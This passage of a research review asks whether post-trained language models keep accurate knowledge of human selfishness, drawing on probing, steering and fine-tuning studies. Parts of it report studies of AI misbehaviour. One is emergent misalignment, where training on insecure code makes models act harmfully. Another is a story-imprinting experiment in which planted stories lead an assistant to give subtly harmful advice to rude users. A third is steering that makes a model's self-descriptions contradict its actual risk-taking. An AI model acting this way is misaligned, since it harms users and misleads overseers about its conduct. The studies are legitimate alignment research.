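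Kang and colleagues are also exploring a tandem for simulating people who lack some of the model's knowledge. The tuned model estimates how likely a person with a given background is to know a fact and, with that probability, accepts a candidate that uses it. A similar rule for the dictator game would accept a generous candidate as often as the tuned model predicts people will be generous, so the result would be only as accurate as that prediction.

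## Whether knowledge of selfish behaviour survives inside the tuned model

Tuned models can still act selfishly, and post-training leaves their stored knowledge of simple facts almost unchanged. It is less clear whether they keep an accurate estimate of how often people are selfish. They forecast groups more accurately when they write out percentages than through their next-word probabilities, which suggests that some knowledge goes unexpressed.

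Researchers can look for knowledge of selfish behaviour in three ways. They can read or alter the network's internal activity, train the model further and see whether earlier behaviour returns, or train one character and see whether the others change. Most results so far concern related subjects, such as geography, gambling or malicious assistants.

### What post-training leaves in place

As a model reads a prompt, each layer represents every token as a list of thousands of numbers, called an activation. A researcher could train a linear probe to predict how much people gave in a dictator game experiment from the activations at the end of the game's instructions. If the probe worked as well on the tuned model as on the base model, but the tuned model's written forecasts were too generous, the knowledge would still be in the tuned model but missing from its forecasts. If the probe worked much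 worse on the tuned model, the knowledge would be lost, or at least stored in a form that a linear probe can't read. The researcher would have to test the probe on experiments it wasn't trained on, because a probe with thousands of inputs could fit a hundred experiments perfectly by chance.

Nobody ran this test in the studies described here, but some of them compared base and tuned models on simpler material. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) gave a model a false statement, such as "The city of Seattle is in France", replaced one activation with the corresponding one from a true statement, and checked whether the model's verdict moved from "false" towards "true". They repeated this for every layer and token to map where the fact is stored. For Llama 3.1 8B, the maps of the base and tuned versions correlated at 0.98 or higher on all seven datasets.

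They also inserted activations from the base model into the tuned model, and vice versa. Activations from the base model nearly always worked in the tuned model, but the reverse often failed. Post-training had therefore kept the old way of representing facts and added new ones.

Du and colleagues looked for directions for truth and refusal, where a direction is a fixed pattern of change across the numbers in an activation. The direction separating true from false statements was nearly the same in the base and tuned models, and a probe trained on the base model was about as accurate on the tuned model as the tuned model's own probe. The refusal direction transferred less well: adding the tuned model's own direction made it refuse all the harmless requests in a test set, but adding the base model's direction made it refuse only 8%.

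So post-training preserved what these models represent about the world and changed how the assistant acts, as both the assistant-only and the expression answers predict. This may not hold for knowledge of selfish behaviour, because how many people keep ten dollars is a frequency rather than a true-or-false fact like whether a city is in France. Preference training also rewards remarks about human nature much more often than remarks about cities.

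Research on emotions is closer to the question of selfish behaviour. According to *Whether, Not Which* (2026), probes for emotional content were as accurate on base models as on their instruction-tuned versions, although tuning had reorganised the activations. Marks and colleagues cite a comparison in which fewer than 1% of the features found were specific to the tuned model. Many of those features concern refusals or questions about the model's own emotions. Marks and colleagues also warn that representations kept from pretraining may be easier to interpret than new ones, which would make researchers more likely to find what had survived.

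### Features for generous and selfish play

*Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* looks inside a tuned model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, as it plays the dictator game. The researchers wrote two prompts that differed in one word, "generous" or "selfish", and recorded the activations at the last token of each. At every layer, they computed

δ = h(generous) − h(selfish)

where h is the activation. They then broke this difference down with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few features drawn from a large dictionary. Each feature i has a direction dᵢ, and its share in the difference is

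Aᵢ = δ · dᵢ

A large positive value means the feature points towards the generous prompt, and a large negative value means it points towards the selfish one. The researchers kept only features that pointed the same way in eight reworded pairs of prompts, then chose the 2,048 with the largest values, about 0.02% of the dictionary.

The researchers tested whether the features affected giving by running the generous prompt with selected features set to their values under the selfish prompt. The group that had the largest effect was 328 features that are more active on reasoning problems than on quick judgements. Changing these lowered average giving by 10.3 percentage points, compared with 0.6 points for a random group of similar size. The reverse swap raised giving under the selfish prompt.

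The researchers also combined the features into a single steering vector f, which they added to the activations under a neutral prompt:

h′ = h + α · f

Positive values of α moved the model towards an even split, and negative values moved it towards giving nothing. In the trust game, the model usually invested 16.4% of its money. The same vector changed this to 43.2% at α = 1 and 2.8% at α = −1. The vector hardly changed the model's answers to three arithmetic puzzles, so it did not simply make all numbers larger or smaller.

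This tuned model can therefore play selfishly without a selfish persona in the prompt, but its default is much closer to generous play. With no persona, it gave 46.4%, compared with 49.1% with the generous persona and 22.1% with the selfish one. Even with the selfish persona, it gave nearly as much as the average human dictator.

None of this shows how the model would expect a thousand strangers to behave. The researchers found the features by contrasting two words in an instruction, and the features promote words such as "zero" and "minimal" on one side and "split" and "equal" on the other. A network could represent all of these without encoding how many people give nothing. Adjusting α until the model gave 28% would reproduce the human average only because the researcher had supplied that figure. The main comparison also lacks a base model, so the generous default may not come from post-training.

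### Separate directions for oneself and for others

Sun and Zhang (2026), in *Persona Vectors in Games*, come closer to distinguishing a choice from a forecast. They gave Qwen 2.5 7B 50 moral dilemmas and instructed it to answer either altruistically or selfishly. They used the average difference in activations between the two kinds of answer as an altruism vector, which they multiplied by a strength β and added at layer 20 of 28. In a dictator game with $100, the model gave $15 on average without steering and up to $55 at β = 3.

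Subtracting the vector had much less effect, and below β = −2 the model's gifts grew again. Sun and Zhang suggest that selfishness may not be the exact opposite of altruism inside the network. The starting amount may also matter, because a model giving $15 cannot give much less, whereas the Llama model started near an even split.

The researchers then built a second vector, for expecting altruism from others. They rewrote the games so that the model had to predict how much the other player would give it, and steered the model with each vector. The expectation vector changed these predictions more than the own-altruism vector did, and more reliably in the intended direction. If post-training mainly changed the model along the own-altruism vector, it could make the assistant much more generous while barely changing its predictions of what others would give.

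That is the best support from inside a network for the view that preference training changes the model's own choices but not its simulations of other people, but it is indirect. Sun and Zhang describe the two vectors as only partially distinct. They steered a single small model. Without steering, it gave well below the human average, so it had no excess generosity to explain. The predictions were about one opponent, "Agent 2", which the model might have taken for another AI.

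Steering also changed what the model said more than what it did. In a game about making amends, an AI judge's altruism ratings tripled between β = 0 and β = 5, while the amount the model paid rose by only half.

Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, examined this kind of gap systematically. They steered four tuned models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and measured how much risk the models took in two gambling tasks and how they described themselves in two questionnaires. The researchers derived one set of steering directions from the models' own choices, by comparing a model's activations in situations where it tended to turn over many cards with those where it turned over few. They derived other sets from written descriptions of risk-takers, general personality profiles, and instructions to take risks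 in a particular task.

The table gives the median effects in units of the spread that random directions produced. The researchers counted an effect as real if it exceeded 3.5.

| Source of the direction | Effect on gambling | Effect on self-description |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own choices | 42.1 | 1.8 |
| Descriptions of risk-takers | 0.7 | 6.6 |
| General personality profiles | 0.4 | 8.9 |
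| Task instructions | 6.2 | 6.9 and 33.4 (two questionnaires) |

Task instructions seemed to affect both a model's gambling and its self-description, but only 32% of the effect on gambling remained after the researchers removed surface cues such as a tendency to pick larger numbers. The researchers could make a model gamble more while describing itself as more cautious, or the reverse, by adding one direction that changed gambling and another that changed self-description, with opposite signs. This worked in 69% to 89% of combinations, depending on the model.

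A tuned model's statements about a trait can therefore be a poor guide to what drives its choices, as the expression answer requires. However, the directions taken from the models' own choices kept only 7% of their effect when the researchers applied them to the other gambling task, so they may encode something like "turn over more cards" instead of a taste for risk. The gap between a model's choices and its predictions about other people might also be larger or smaller than this gap between its choices and its self-descriptions.

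### What retraining can and can't show

If a tuned model's forecasts are wrong, further training might correct them. Binz and colleagues estimate that Centaur, a model fine-tuned on records of psychological experiments, improved by an average of d = 0.28 (standard error 0.10) on unseen tasks. That is more than twice the average loss from instruction tuning. Whether post-training damages a model's predictions of people therefore depends on what developers train for.

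Centaur may have learned about people from the records it was trained on, rather than recovered knowledge that ordinary post-training had hidden. The records contain a great deal of such information, and a model can learn it whether or not it knew it before. The same training would also teach a base model, which has lost no knowledge to post-training.

The size of the gain also suggests new learning. Binz and colleagues measure the effects of post-training against the corresponding base model. If they measured Centaur the same way, a model that had only recovered what post-training removed would match its base model and score zero. The gain of 0.28 would then have to come from something else, such as new information about people or practice with the transcript format, which the unseen tasks also used.

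Retraining can show that the knowledge survived only if the retraining data doesn't contain it. Suppose a tuned model's dictator game forecasts returned to the human figures after retraining on a few hundred records of memory experiments, with no money or sharing in them. The records could not have taught the model how much people give, so it must have known already. If the forecasts improved only after the model saw dictator game results, and no faster than those of a model that never had the knowledge, the tuned model would probably have lost it.

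Even if a model quickly recovered accurate forecasts after seeing a few dictator games, this would not settle whether its knowledge of selfish behaviour had survived post-training. It could have learned from those examples to subtract 25 points from forecasts like those GPT-4 made for the all-or-nothing games. In that case, the ranking of the games would have survived, but the overall level of generosity would have come from the new data.

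In emergent misalignment, fine-tuning a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, makes it behave harmfully in unrelated conversations. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that fine-tuning on a small amount of harmless data can reverse this change, even when the data are unrelated to alignment. Such data could hardly have taught the model good conduct from scratch, so its earlier disposition must have survived. But this is evidence about how the assistant behaves, and its beliefs about other people might not recover as easily.

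### The persona-selection account

Marks and colleagues propose a general hypothesis about post-training called the persona selection model. In pretraining, the network learns to simulate many characters, including real people, fictional ones and AI systems. Post-training then selects and refines one character, the Assistant. To predict the effect of a training example, they ask what sort of character would give that answer to that prompt, and expect the Assistant to become more like that character. Someone who slips security flaws into code without being asked is more likely to be malicious, which would explain emergent misalignment.

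In its strictest form, the account treats fine-tuning as updating on evidence. A simple calculation shows why this favours the assistant-only answer. Let one hypothesis be that the Assistant is generous and other people are as pretraining described them, and the other that everyone is generous. Suppose that pretraining has made the first hypothesis 99 times as probable as the second. After a training example in which the Assistant shares its money, the new odds are

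99 × P(Assistant shares | first hypothesis) / P(Assistant shares | second hypothesis)

Both hypotheses predict that the Assistant will share, so the ratio of the two probabilities is about 1. The odds would stay at 99 to 1 even after a million such examples, because the model would learn only about the Assistant from them, not about bus drivers.

Marks and colleagues consider the strict form too strong, and they raise the main objection to their own account, which is that something other than the Assistant's character may also shape what a tuned model writes. In their coin-flip experiment, the tuned model's preferences affected what it predicted a user would report, although the user is a different character. They suggest that the Assistant's traits might carry over to every character, that the network might have learned to expect stories that turn out as the Assistant would like, or that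 the network might have preferences of its own.

Leakage of the Assistant's traits into other characters is the possibility most relevant to selfishness, and it makes the account less predictive. If the Assistant's generosity may or may not leak into the bus driver, the account is compatible with both the assistant-only and the simulation answers. Experiments have to determine how much leaks and into which characters.

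Some evidence suggests that the original text predictor survives inside the tuned model. When Claude Opus 4.6 was given a request for a poem about cats without chat formatting, it continued the request as part of a computer file, much as a base model might. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 always changed the subject when given the opening of an anthrax recipe in the same plain format. In the studies by Binz and colleagues and by Shapira and colleagues, tuned models still did worse than base models when given plain text. If tuned models do retain knowledge of selfish behaviour without expressing it, changing the format is not enough to bring it out.

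### Training one character and testing another

In a transfer experiment, a researcher trains one character's choices and then tests characters that the training did not mention. If training the assistant to share also made the model predict more sharing by strangers, the training would have changed more than the assistant's own choices. The researcher could then retrain the assistant to keep its money, using no data about people. If the model's forecasts became accurate again, its knowledge of selfish behaviour would have survived the first training; otherwise, that knowledge might have been overwritten.

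Betley and colleagues found that models can describe habits they acquired in fine-tuning, though nobody trained them to do so. Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) built on this work in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*. They trained Gemma 2 9B to prefer risky gambles, then asked it questions such as "Which do you prefer: risk or safety?" Every answer matched the training, even when they had adjusted only a tiny part of one layer. The questions were all about the model itself, so the experiment shows transfer from choices to self-description but doesn't test whether the training also changes how the model describes other people.

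The result seems to conflict with that of Kocielnik and colleagues, whose choice-based directions barely affected self-description. But the methods differ, because fine-tuning could make any change that produced risky answers, while Kocielnik and colleagues used whatever already distinguished a model's bolder choices from its more cautious ones. Self-description also does not always match behaviour after fine-tuning. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) trained Qwen 2.5 32B on six kinds of harmful material. Of the resulting models that behaved harmfully, some described themselves as misaligned, while others identified as aligned AI systems.

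*Story Imprinting* (2026) directly tests whether behaviour transfers from characters in stories to the assistant. In one experiment, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short stories in which one person helps another. In 100 of them, the helper is insulted and from then on gives subtly harmful advice. After training, the assistant gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations with a user who turned rude, and in none of those with users who stayed polite.

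Even unspoken attitudes carried over. Another set of stories described a helper whose body language suggested a dislike of spreadsheets, though the helper never said so and gave good advice about them. After these stories, the assistant, Kimi K2.6, chose a spreadsheet task over one involving emotional support 16% of the time, compared with 43% after neutral stories and 66% after stories in which the helper seemed to enjoy spreadsheets.

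Transfer depended on how closely the characters resembled each other. The researchers trained Kimi on stories in which helpful and dismissive people reacted differently when told not to do something. For example, helpful people began to talk about bees and dismissive people about crows. The assistant adopted the helpful characters' habit about 50% of the time and the dismissive characters' habit about 10% of the time. The pattern reversed when a prompt told the model to be dismissive. A base model trained on the same stories behaved similarly.

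These experiments measure how changes to simulated people affect the assistant, whereas preference training would have to affect simulated people through changes to the assistant. There is some reason to expect similar effects in both directions, because in the approximate equation for spillover between prompts, the overlap K is the same whichever prompt the developer trains on. However, the equation holds only for small training steps, and post-training takes many. If spillover is roughly symmetric, the assistant's generosity should spread most to simulated people who resemble it, such as polite professionals, and least to misers.

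Being human would probably not stop the simulated bus driver from taking on the assistant's trained behaviour. In preliminary experiments, stories about AI characters influenced the assistant no more than stories about people did. The similarities that matter can also be surprising. The assistant picked up habits from characters with mugs and sweatshirts from elite universities 49.6% of the time, but from otherwise identical characters with mugs and sweatshirts from less selective universities 21.7% of the time. By this logic, a simulated Yale student might share more with the assistant than a simulated bus driver would, for reasons unrelated to how Yale students behave.

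*Story Imprinting* presents its results as complicating the persona-selection account. A story about two people is not evidence about what the Assistant is like, and no familiar type of character talks about bees when told not to do something. But the transfer may depend on the form of the training text. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, traced the features behind emergent misalignment to web documents about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on those documents did not reliably make models misaligned, while fine-tuning on artificial questions and answers with the same content did. The stories in *Story Imprinting* were also artificial, and in most of the experiments the assistant wrote them in reply to a user. Much less transferred when the researchers trained the base model on the stories mixed with ordinary text.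 Incidental kindness or cruelty in ordinary text may therefore spread between characters less than these experiments suggest.

### Simulated people after harmful training

Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, tested whether training the assistant changes how a model plays other people. They fine-tuned one copy of each of four chat models on insecure code and another on secure code. Every version then answered a questionnaire about moral values as 100 different people, one of them "a senior tour guide specialized in Himalayan flora", and answered each question ten times per person. They repeated the experiment on GPT-4o with a personality questionnaire.

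| Share of GPT-4o's answers at either end of the scale | Before extra training | After secure code | After insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral values | 19% | 48% | 73% |
| Personality | 30% | 27% | 60% |

After training on insecure code, all four models simulated people who gave more extreme and less consistent answers. Costa and Vicente's measure of consistency fell by an average of 75%, so the spread between repeated answers to the same question roughly quadrupled. The models' general knowledge did not measurably decline, so they had not simply become less capable.

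Training on the assistant's code changed how the models portrayed people who had nothing to do with code, which is evidence against the view that training changes only the assistant's own choices. Costa and Vicente argue that the models had become worse at keeping characters distinct; the simulated people did not simply take on the assistant's new malice. Much of the inconsistency also appeared after training on secure code, which lowered the researchers' measure by 60%, so some of the damage may come from narrow fine-tuning of any kind.

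If ordinary post-training had a similar effect, simulated people could become cruder without becoming kinder. That would fit how the chatbots made selfish players too selfish and unselfish players too generous, but it would not explain why GPT-4's forecasts were too generous on average. However, Costa and Vicente started from chat models, so their results don't show what the first round of post-training does to a base model.

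They also looked for where the damage was inside one of the four models, Qwen3 235B, by giving it 1,000 persona prompts and measuring how many independent directions the activations varied along at each of its 94 layers. Averaged over all layers, the insecure-code version had lost about half a percentage point more of this variety than the secure-code version. At the last layer, just before the model outputs a word, the difference was 7 points. In most of the network, then, the tour guide's representation was still about as distinct from the other characters' as before, and the loss was greatest near the output. This is the kind of pattern the expression answer would lead us to expect, but the evidence comes from a single training run of each kind, and distinct representations of people don't show that the model knows how selfish those people are.
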